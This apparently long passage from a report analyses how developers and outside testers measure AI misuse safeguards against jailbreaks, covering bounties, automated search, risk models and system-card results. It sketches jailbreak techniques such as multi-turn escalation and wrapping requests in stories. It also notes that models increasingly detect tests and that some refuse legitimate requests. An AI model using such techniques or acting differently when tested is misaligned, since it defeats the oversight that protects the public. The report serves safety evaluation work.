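The result depends on the rules for judging success, and Clymer and colleagues compare three. The developer can hide the correct answers and penalize wrong submissions, which is the most realistic rule because a real attacker who trusts a false answer loses time. It can hide the answers but let people submit without penalty, up to once every five minutes, as Anthropic did in one of its bounties. Or it can give testers the correct answers at the start, so they can immediately see where the model is wrong. This last rule makes the task easiest, so it gives the most cautious estimate of the safeguards' strength.

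The main weakness is that a developer rarely knows how many people tried to find a jailbreak, or for how long. A month without a valid report could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the prize was too small to interest good attackers. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also prefer to keep it or sell it to others. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer looks for jailbreaks on black markets and buys them when the price falls below what an amateur attacker might conceivably pay. The price is also a useful measurement, since it is what an attacker with money but no skill would have to spend.

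### Automated search

A program can build attacks from known components, send thousands of them to a model and keep the ones that work. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses this approach to score each model by the average dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak. If the search finds none, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. The reasoning resembles that for failed attacks. Under the same assumption of a constant rate, if a search spends $3,000 without finding a universal jailbreak, the average cost is probably at least about $1,000.

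Automated search is repeatable, and its cost in dollars is easier to compare across models than the hours spent by two different red teams. But the search program can only combine the components it is given, so a person with a good idea may find a jailbreak at low cost even when the program's cost is high. FAR.AI also had experts guide the combinations and compared the results with those of random search, which is a sensible check because experienced attackers do not search at random. The measured cost can also change for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, if it includes what the developer charges for access, a price rise makes the same safeguards look stronger.

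Each method misses something, so the best evidence for a release combines them: a fixed test set to catch old weaknesses that have returned, automated search to cover many variants, and experts and bounties to find weaknesses nobody had listed. For the release decision, the effort needed for a universal jailbreak is a more useful measure than an average success rate, because it is closer to the work an attacker has to do.

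### Over-refusal and the cost of a good score

A developer can improve each of these scores by making its model refuse more, so testers also have to report how often the model refuses harmless requests. Those requests should resemble the forbidden ones, because a model that answers questions about cooking may still refuse most questions about immunology.

Even a small rate of over-refusal affects many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose Heron receives ten million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will block about 100,000 harmless requests. At 0.1 per cent it would still block about 10,000, or a hundred for every dangerous request. A developer that loosens the classifier to block fewer harmless requests will probably let some attacks through, so a reader needs to know both the over-refusal rate and the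 rate at which jailbreaks succeed at the setting the developer released. Otherwise, a company could report its jailbreak results at a strict setting and its over-refusal rate at a loose one.

Researchers already report unsafe answers and over-refusal together. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* uses four benchmarks to measure unsafe answers and five to measure over-refusal, then combines the results into an F1 score, a kind of average that is low if either component is low. The combined score is convenient for comparing training methods but less suitable for deciding on a release, because a model could make up for a few dangerous answers by being more helpful about harmless subjects.

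### Anthropic's case against single prompts and refusal rates

Anthropic, itself a developer, criticizes common tests in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026). It argues that a claim that one model is safer than another is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic uses "safety eval" for any test of whether a model does the right thing with a given input. This includes tests of safeguards against attackers, but also cases where ordinary users might come to harm by accident.

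Anthropic's first complaint is about refusal rates. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, gives the example of a model that declines every conversation about suicide. It would get an excellent refusal score but fail people who needed support or directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

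This affects how testers should grade an attack. If the grader looks only for a refusal, an answer that explains how vaccines work but leaves out every dangerous step counts as a successful jailbreak. An answer that opens with a warning and then gives the dangerous step may count as safe. According to Business Standard, Anthropic is concerned that AI graders make the second mistake, and that they may also favour longer answers and models from their own developer. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. A grader that misses one successful attack in five would reduce a true success rate of 6 per cent to a reported 4.8 per cent, just under xAI's limit.

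Anthropic's second complaint is about testing with single prompts. It argues that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. In one of its examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem innocent, and only the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit.

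Anthropic's remedy is to have one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This rule makes sense for dangerous information, because the user keeps whatever a single bad answer reveals. But it also means that longer conversations raise the failure rate. If each reply has an independent 1 per cent chance of being bad, a model fails about 10 per cent of ten-reply conversations and about 26 per cent of thirty-reply ones, so testers should report how long the conversations were. The simulated user also has to be a capable attacker, because one that stops after a few polite attempts would make the safeguards look better than they are.

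Anthropic also advises testers to use new questions, in case the model saw the old ones in training, and to report statistical uncertainty. Its separate guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for single-prompt tests and 100 for complex conversations. Those sizes suit the study of everyday behaviour, but 100 conversations are too few to test for catastrophic misuse, because even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

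Anthropic has an interest in how people judge the models it develops and tests. But the advice would make flattering results harder to get, for Anthropic as much as for its rivals. The advice improves the measurement but doesn't settle how low a failure rate has to be.

### Pass marks and AISI's five principles

Cisco has proposed two simple tests for release, according to SC Media. A developer would hold back a model for further review if its results got worse by more than three percentage points on the attacks and types of content with the highest success rates. A manual review would also be required if the attack success rates for single prompts and conversations differed by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15 models. These rules are easy to apply, but both measure differences in success rates, so a model jailbroken by 60 per cent of single prompts and 62 per cent of conversations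 would pass if it was no worse than its predecessor.

AISI starts from the harm that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers:

1. State the requirements. The developer writes down what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers, and on what assumptions. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
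2. Make a safeguards plan. It covers measures that stop a user from getting harmful help, measures that keep attackers from reaching the system at all, and measures that keep both effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is a separate matter.
3. Document the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
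4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate on the day of release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are together sufficient, and write a justification. AISI sees value in letting relevant third parties criticize it and in publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

A developer that states its requirement first cannot easily adjust it to suit the test results. It must also describe the attacker in that first step, a detail missing from xAI's numerical limit. The AI Security Institute (AISI) supplies a template of questions, which its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes as a lightweight aid for developers.

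The principles contain no pass mark, so a company could follow all five steps and still set itself an undemanding requirement. The AI Security Institute (AISI) took up this problem in a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. It uses a worked example of a safety case to address which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk.

### From red-teaming hours to a release decision

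Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI and the nonprofit Redwood Research, imagine a developer whose assistant could help people cause some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. This developer needs a safety case that depends on safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts this kind with an inability safety case, in which the developer only has to argue that the model lacks the ability to help cause the harm.

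It first expresses its risk level as a number, such as a maximum for the expected number of deaths the assistant causes per year. It then describes the attackers it is worried about, who are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 each. A serious attempt takes them more than two weeks.

#### What the safeguards cost an attacker

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make. Red-teamers try to get them answered in any order and by any method. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

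Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer measures their effect separately. A second team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. When testers would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds that time to their score. The developer then combines the curves into one estimate of how many hours the safeguards delay an attacker.

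#### How many attackers would persist

The developer next has to estimate how many people would put in those hours. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk in any scenario as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *P*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* hours of work, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of attempts by the hours people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

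The developer needs this figure for the world without the assistant, with success curve *P*₀, and for the world with the protected assistant, with curve *P*₂. The difference is the risk that the release adds. (The published formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.) To get *P*₂, the developer starts from *P*₁, the curve for the unprotected assistant, and adds the delay:

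*P*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *P*₁(*r*/*Q*)

*Q* is the number of requests an attacker makes per hour of work with the unprotected assistant, so *r*/*Q* is the time needed for *r* requests. *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then.

This example uses invented numbers for Heron. Suppose 100 people a year start an attempt. For simplicity, assume each has no chance of success before a certain number of hours and a one in 1,000 chance when they reach it.

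| Situation | Hours needed | People a year who persist that long | Expected successes per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Heron | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Heron without safeguards | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Heron with safeguards that cost 300 hours | 700 | 8 | 8 |
| Heron with safeguards that cost 400 hours | 800 | 6 | 6 |

Without safeguards, Heron adds 15 expected successes per 1,000 years. Safeguards that take an attacker 300 hours to bypass reduce that to three. If the company's limit is two, it cannot release Heron yet. Stronger safeguards that take 400 hours to bypass would reduce the number to one, and the company could then release the model.

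The calculation also shows why no single number of red-teaming hours could be enough for every model. If Heron's successor cut the work from 400 hours to 200, safeguards that add 400 hours would bring the attacker's total to only 600. The company would need safeguards that add 600 hours to bring it back to 800.

#### How fast the developer fixes flaws

An estimate made before release goes out of date once thousands of people start looking for jailbreaks. In the example, the developer therefore keeps red-teaming while the model is in use and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

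To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Attempts begin at random times, and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day and makes all the safeguards useless. From then on, every attempt under way advances as fast as it would with the unprotected assistant. The simulated risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that responded within one month had time to spare.

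The risk rises slowly because each attempt takes a long time. Someone who spends 15 hours a week on a project needs about six months to put in 400 hours. A universal jailbreak that works for one month speeds up only part of that project.

The developer's rule is to release the model if the estimated risk is below the limit and would stay below it long enough for the developer to respond, even if the safeguards suddenly collapsed. The safety case sets out the claims supporting the conclusion that the model meets this rule, with evidence for each, so that critics can challenge specific claims.

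### Where the example is weakest

Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can make each of them cautious enough. Some assumptions are harder to make cautious than others.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that an attacker gains nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day. In the example, experts put the useful maximum at three. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak could ask every foreseeable question within a day and save the answers, so a fix the day after would come too late. On the other hand, much of the difficulty in laboratory work comes from unforeseen problems, and the attacker has to come back with each new one. How well the assumption holds depends on the particular harm, and the claim that daily fixes limit the damage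 relies heavily on it.

Another difficulty is that the three months in the simulation run from the day the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month to respond starts only when it notices the jailbreak. If a small group kept the jailbreak secret for ten weeks, a developer that took a month to respond would miss the three-month limit. Offering a bounty and monitoring black markets make such a delay less likely, but they work poorly against people who don't want to sell the jailbreak.

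Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts stays fixed. But a capable assistant, or news of a jailbreak, may encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. Suppose the release of Heron doubled the number of attempts from 100 to 200 and nothing else changed, including the strength of the safeguards. With safeguards that take 400 hours to defeat, the expected successes would rise from six to 12 per 1,000 years, compared with five in a world without Heron. The added risk would be seven per 1,000 years, more than three times the limit.

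Willingness to persist is just as hard to estimate, because researchers can rarely survey people who plan mass murder. If ten people a year, rather than six, would persist for 800 hours, the added risk would be five. The developer also needs to know how much the unprotected model helps a novice. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that current safety evaluations emphasize fixed benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming, and that researchers should measure uplift directly. Without direct measurements, the curve for the unprotected model is largely expert guesswork, even if the red-teaming results are precise.

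The example also assumes that the assistant behaves in tests as it will after release. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2025 that language models could not deceive their testers reliably enough to survive safety testing. That argument needs rechecking with each new generation of models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models are getting better at noticing artificial test environments. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The study concerned misbehaviour by the models themselves, so it offers only limited reassurance about jailbreaks.

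Given all this doubt, a developer would do better to publish a range of results and show which input changes the decision than to assume the worst at every step. Clymer and colleagues warn that worst-case evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. In Heron's case, a reader of the published range would see that the release depends more on guesses about the attackers than on another 50 hours of red-teaming.

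The method suits harms that take an attacker weeks of work and many requests. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that need only a few answers or unfold within days, too fast for the developer to respond. Safeguards against those harms have to prevent the first success. To show that fewer than one attack in 10,000 gets through, a developer would need about 30,000 failed attacks of every kind it could think of.

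## What do developers report about their own models?

Developers publish some of their safeguard measurements in the system cards for new models. OpenAI's 2026 cards include many of these measurements, with mixed results. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is better at hacking, and reported that four outside teams had found no jailbreak that met its criteria. Astra's safeguards are probably stronger, but the teams worked under different conditions, and it is hard to tell from the cards how much stronger.

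### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Developers turned to classifiers because refusal training alone kept failing against jailbreaks. In January 2025, Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers, a system based on a "constitution", or list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. A language model wrote many prompts and answers that followed or broke the rules, and Anthropic added versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate more training material.

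Anthropic first had people attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use.

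Anthropic then tested a more practical version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. With refusal training alone, 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded, and adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent.

That February, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. No one had found a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of testing the prototype, but by the rule of three, that showed only that finding one probably takes at least 1,000 hours on average. It is therefore not surprising that someone found one in the public demonstration.

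Anthropic published a successor in January 2026. The old output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss text that looked innocent on its own. The new classifier checks both together. To save compute, Anthropic added a lightweight probe that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The combined system used about one-fortieth of the compute that the new classifier would need on its own, and it refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An obvious weak point is that the new classifier never checks exchanges the probe fails to flag.

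### How much the classifiers have to do

OpenAI adopted a similar design. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna, all rated High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added "activation classifiers", which monitor the model's internal activity during higher-risk uses. If that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check is run on it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

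A two-stage scan also covers every conversation with all three models. A fast classifier flags conversations about the dangerous subjects, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether an answer belongs to a forbidden category. Accounts that keep triggering these systems can face further review and a ban.

OpenAI measured this monitoring on difficult examples that included borderline requests from real users. The figures are for recall, the share of dangerous examples that the monitors flagged:

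| Field | Prompt check | Answer check | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure appears to count an example as caught if either check flagged it. If the two checks failed independently, together they would miss about 1.3 per cent of the biology examples and 5.1 per cent of the cybersecurity ones. They actually missed 5.2 and 19.4 per cent, which suggests that they tend to miss the same examples. In cybersecurity, the prompt check adds almost nothing to the answer check. Recall in everyday use may well be higher, since OpenAI chose hard cases, but a skilled attacker would also choose hard cases.

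OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how GPT-5.6 Sol responded to a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with its production safeguards switched off. Sol refused 5.8 per cent of the prompts about high-risk biology and 59 per cent of those about cybersecurity. OpenAI had chosen prompts that worked on its earlier models, so these rates don't measure how Sol responds in normal use. An attacker with good prompts could get past Sol's refusal training in biology nearly every time, leaving the classifiers to stop the answers.

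Anthropic relies on added safeguards in a similar way. For models that need ASL-3 safeguards, one of its Risk Reports lists real-time classifiers first, followed by monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty, with no separate heading for refusal training. Anthropic also found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than its predecessor in several tests of models acting as agents, including prompt injection tests, but its added safeguards closed the gap in practice. Developers can update a classifier much faster than they can retrain a model, which is probably one reason they now rely more on added safeguards.

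### GPT-5.6 and the jailbreaks AISI found

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 concentrated on universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The figure is in units of one Nvidia A100 chip, which would have to run for about 80 years to do the same work. OpenAI then used the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to see whether it was useful for real work:

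| Condition | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, strengthened safeguards | 0% |

This test is well designed. Some jailbreaks confuse a model so badly that its answers become useless, and the first two rows show that this one did not. The difference between 83 and 10 per cent measures the effect of the original safeguards. The final zero is less informative because OpenAI had already studied this attack and strengthened the safeguards against it. The zero shows that the fix worked, but not how long it would take to find another jailbreak.

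OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organizations, which had access from 3 June and worked for more than a month, including during the limited preview that began on 26 June. The testers saw much more than a real attacker would, including the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' labels for each attempt. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of the teams' findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were or how long each one took.

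AISI had similar access, but its testers found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of them), and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

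Even allowing for AISI's inside view, its discovery of a universal jailbreak within hours is a poor result after a search of 700,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.6 when the best available evidence suggested that more universal jailbreaks existed. The company had other layers of protection, and its framework allows it to rely on monitoring instead of robustness. But the card does not support the conclusion that Sol's cyber safeguards were hard for experts to break.

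### GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, OpenAI explained that it had improved the surrounding safeguards for GPT-5.6 and had since put more work into the model's own refusals. The fixed jailbreak prompts show a large change. These are refusal rates without production safeguards, and they include two smaller models that OpenAI added to the family on 22 September:

| Type of prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
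|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. Half of the prompts also came from attackers that had supplied training material for Astra. OpenAI kept the attacker that wrote the other half out of training, which is good practice, but the table gives one figure for both halves. Astra failed on 8.5 per cent of the cybersecurity prompts. If all of those failures were on the held-out attacker's prompts, Astra's failure rate on that half would be 17 per cent.

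OpenAI also thinks that some of Luna's scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over a conversation. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, which is much harder than resisting a single attempt. It did better than earlier models, even though these attackers differed considerably from those used in its training. In July, OpenAI had called its results on an earlier form of this test "directional rather than definitive", partly because a mistake by the automated grader can also produce a failure.

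#### Attacks on the complete system

OpenAI first tried known attacks on Astra with its safeguards switched on. Known cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed. OpenAI then searched for new methods and found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It added mitigations and continued testing them. Its account does not give the number of new jailbreaks, how general they were, or how often they worked after the changes.

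One part of this automated work took about 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking programs. Because the figure is partial and OpenAI considers its newer attackers more efficient, it does not mean that OpenAI tested Astra less than GPT-5.6.

Four private organizations then looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI first checked how much forbidden material an attack unlocked, then whether the model remained capable enough for the attack to matter. This is a sensible way to rate severity, but it differs from what OpenAI described for GPT-5.6, where forbidden output on several examples was enough for a first pass, so some attacks that counted in June might not have counted in August. The testers' access may have changed too. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but OpenAI doesn't mention giving them the monitor's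 reasoning, which GPT-5.6's testers had. OpenAI also doesn't say how long the testing lasted.

OpenAI does not mention AISI in its account of Astra's jailbreak testing. This is the most important omission, since AISI's testers repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6. If they had attacked Astra with the same access and failed, that would have been much stronger evidence of improvement than anything OpenAI reports.

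#### What the stronger safeguards cost users

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, tested Astra's biology safeguards with its own question set, BioTIER. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, BioTIER measures whether a model can tell high-risk requests from harmless ones, and the best models correctly refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk ones. The test contains no jailbreaks. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused more harmless requests, allowing 95.3 per cent of them, down from 99 per cent.

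Astra did better on both measures in OpenAI's own biology test. It responded safely to 99.8 per cent of severe requests and refused 2.2 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 1.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model alone, while SecureBio tested it with its safeguards, so one might expect SecureBio to find a higher refusal rate. The most likely explanation for the different results is that SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about which requests a model should refuse. SecureBio also found in its earlier assessment that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers varied greatly in how risky they were.

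In cybersecurity, restrictions on a model can hinder people who defend computer systems, because they often need a working demonstration of an attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks under standard access and 92 per cent for vetted users of a programme called Daybreak Blue. Stealing a vetted user's account could therefore be worth more to a criminal than most jailbreaks. OpenAI includes compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and individual members must turn on extra account security to use the programme.

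### Claude Fable 5 and the fallback model

Anthropic separates public and vetted access even more explicitly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, describes one underlying model released in two forms. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is for the public and has added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other subjects. These classifiers are important because Anthropic believes that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons.

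When a classifier triggers, Fable 5 passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests of skills such as developing exploits. This shows that the classifiers detect ordinary cybersecurity requests, but testers have to attack the classifiers to learn whether they also detect disguised ones.

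Anthropic's staff did so, as did AISI, participants in an outside bug bounty and other external testers. Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is a stronger claim than OpenAI could have made about GPT-5.6, but it doesn't specify how much effort a break would take. Safeguards that a skilled team could break in 50 hours and safeguards that would take it 5,000 could both fit the description, but only the latter would hold for long after a public release.

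The fallback makes over-refusal less disruptive, which lets Anthropic set its classifiers more strictly. The blogger thezvi still complains, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the range of biology questions that send a user to Opus 4.8 is sometimes "comically" broad. Fable 5's users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which helps Anthropic with monitoring but is a drawback for a hospital or law firm that handles confidential material.

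OpenAI does something similar with GPT-5.6. Its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. They also block some innocent users, so OpenAI lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Which results can be compared

| Test | What testers attacked | Result | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025, machine-written prompts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% succeeded without classifiers, 4.4% with them | The same model with and without classifiers |
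| OpenAI's fixed cyber jailbreaks | Models without production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, Astra 91.5% | OpenAI's models, allowing for prompts chosen to beat the older ones |
| OpenAI's best automated jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | 10% of tasks solved, then 0% | Before and after the repair |
| Four private teams, each model | Complete systems | GPT-5.6: findings mitigated; Astra: none that met the criteria | Weak, because the criteria and possibly the access changed |
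| AISI's testing | GPT-5.6 with safeguards | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | Other systems AISI tests with similar access |
| SecureBio's BioTIER | Complete systems, no jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%, Astra 82.9% | Any models given the same questions |
| Anthropic's cyber red-teaming | Fable 5 with safeguards | "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | None from the verdict alone |

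SecureBio's test allows the most direct comparison because an outsider chose the questions and put them to both models, but it measures responses to plain requests, not jailbreaks. Customers can't use the jailbreak results in the table to compare Anthropic's safeguards with OpenAI's. Each company wrote its own attack prompts, and because publishing them would spoil the tests, outsiders can't check whether one company's prompts are easier.

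The companies also define success differently. In 2025, Anthropic's testers had to get detailed answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak. OpenAI's testers of GPT-5.6 had to get forbidden output on "multiple examples". A jailbreak that worked on six out of ten questions would not meet Anthropic's definition but could meet OpenAI's. A company with the stricter definition will report fewer universal jailbreaks, even if its safeguards are no better.

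Most of OpenAI's baselines are its own earlier models, so a new model can look good because its predecessor was weak. Progress from 59 to 91.5 per cent is useful to know about, but a customer choosing a model also needs to know how it compares with a competitor's, and a regulator needs to know whether 91.5 per cent is enough.

Jailbreak results also depend on the model's settings. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest. That is reasonable for estimating everyday harm, but an attacker can choose whichever setting is easiest to break. Cisco found that turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate of attacks spread over several exchanges. The useful figure for jailbreaks is therefore the one from the setting least resistant to attack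 that still gives the attacker a capable model.

### Why the companies withhold detail

OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes its internal Safeguards Report and leaves out information that could help attackers. OpenAI showed the three detailed biological scenarios it uses to test its safeguards only to selected outside experts, because describing a plausible route to a weapon could itself be dangerous. For similar reasons, it did not name the products in which Astra found unpatched flaws.

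These are good reasons to withhold prompts, classifier rules and attack scenarios, but not to withhold how many jailbreaks the testers found, how many hours they worked, or how often the monitors stopped harmless requests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows that it can publish such results safely. The card reported that AISI had broken the safeguards in every round, often within hours, which isn't enough information to build a jailbreak.

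The summary of Astra's safeguards also gives no pass mark, although OpenAI staff are supposed to set one for each safeguard under the company's framework. Attackers would learn little from a published pass mark that they could not learn by trying jailbreaks themselves. Outsiders could use it to judge whether refusing 91.5 per cent of cyber jailbreaks was a comfortable pass, a narrow one or a failure that other safeguards had to make up for.

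## What do outside testers find?

Outside testers can run the same attacks on models from several developers, a comparison the companies' own system cards can't provide. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs a public leaderboard of safeguards, found hundreds in models from Google and xAI and none in the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two results are compatible, mainly because FAR.AI used a much weaker kind of attack.

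### AISI's record

The AI Security Institute (AISI) summarizes two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's safeguard tests, Davies (2025) explains that his team looks for universal jailbreaks, not one-off lapses such as a single toxic reply.

An attacker using the jailbreaks that AISI found could get forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

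AISI found that the newer of two leading systems, released six months apart, took more effort to jailbreak on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

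The fortyfold difference does not show that any developer improved its safeguards that much, because AISI didn't name the systems or say whether one company made both. Part of the gap also arose because the first expert could use a weakness that somebody else had found. Seven hours is one working day, whereas in the invented case of Heron, the company could release the model only if an attacker would need about 400 hours to get past the safeguards. Heron's attackers were novices, though, and AISI's testers are specialists.

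How hard a model is to jailbreak depends nearly as much on the subject of the request as on the model. Davies reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Its later jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 fit this pattern, since they were for hacking, where safeguards have generally been weaker than in biology.

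### How FAR.AI tested four companies' models

AISI's report does not name the models, so customers cannot use it to find out which is better protected. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* names the models it covers. FAR.AI tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026.

FAR.AI started from 67 jailbreak techniques. It adapted most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few itself. Some techniques place the harmful request inside other text, such as a story or an unfinished document. Others add pressure, disguise the wording, or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

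The testers tried 1,500 of these attacks on each company's model. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 from techniques that tend to work. All 1,500 were static, meaning they didn't change in response to the model's replies. Some included a second message, but FAR.AI had written it in advance.

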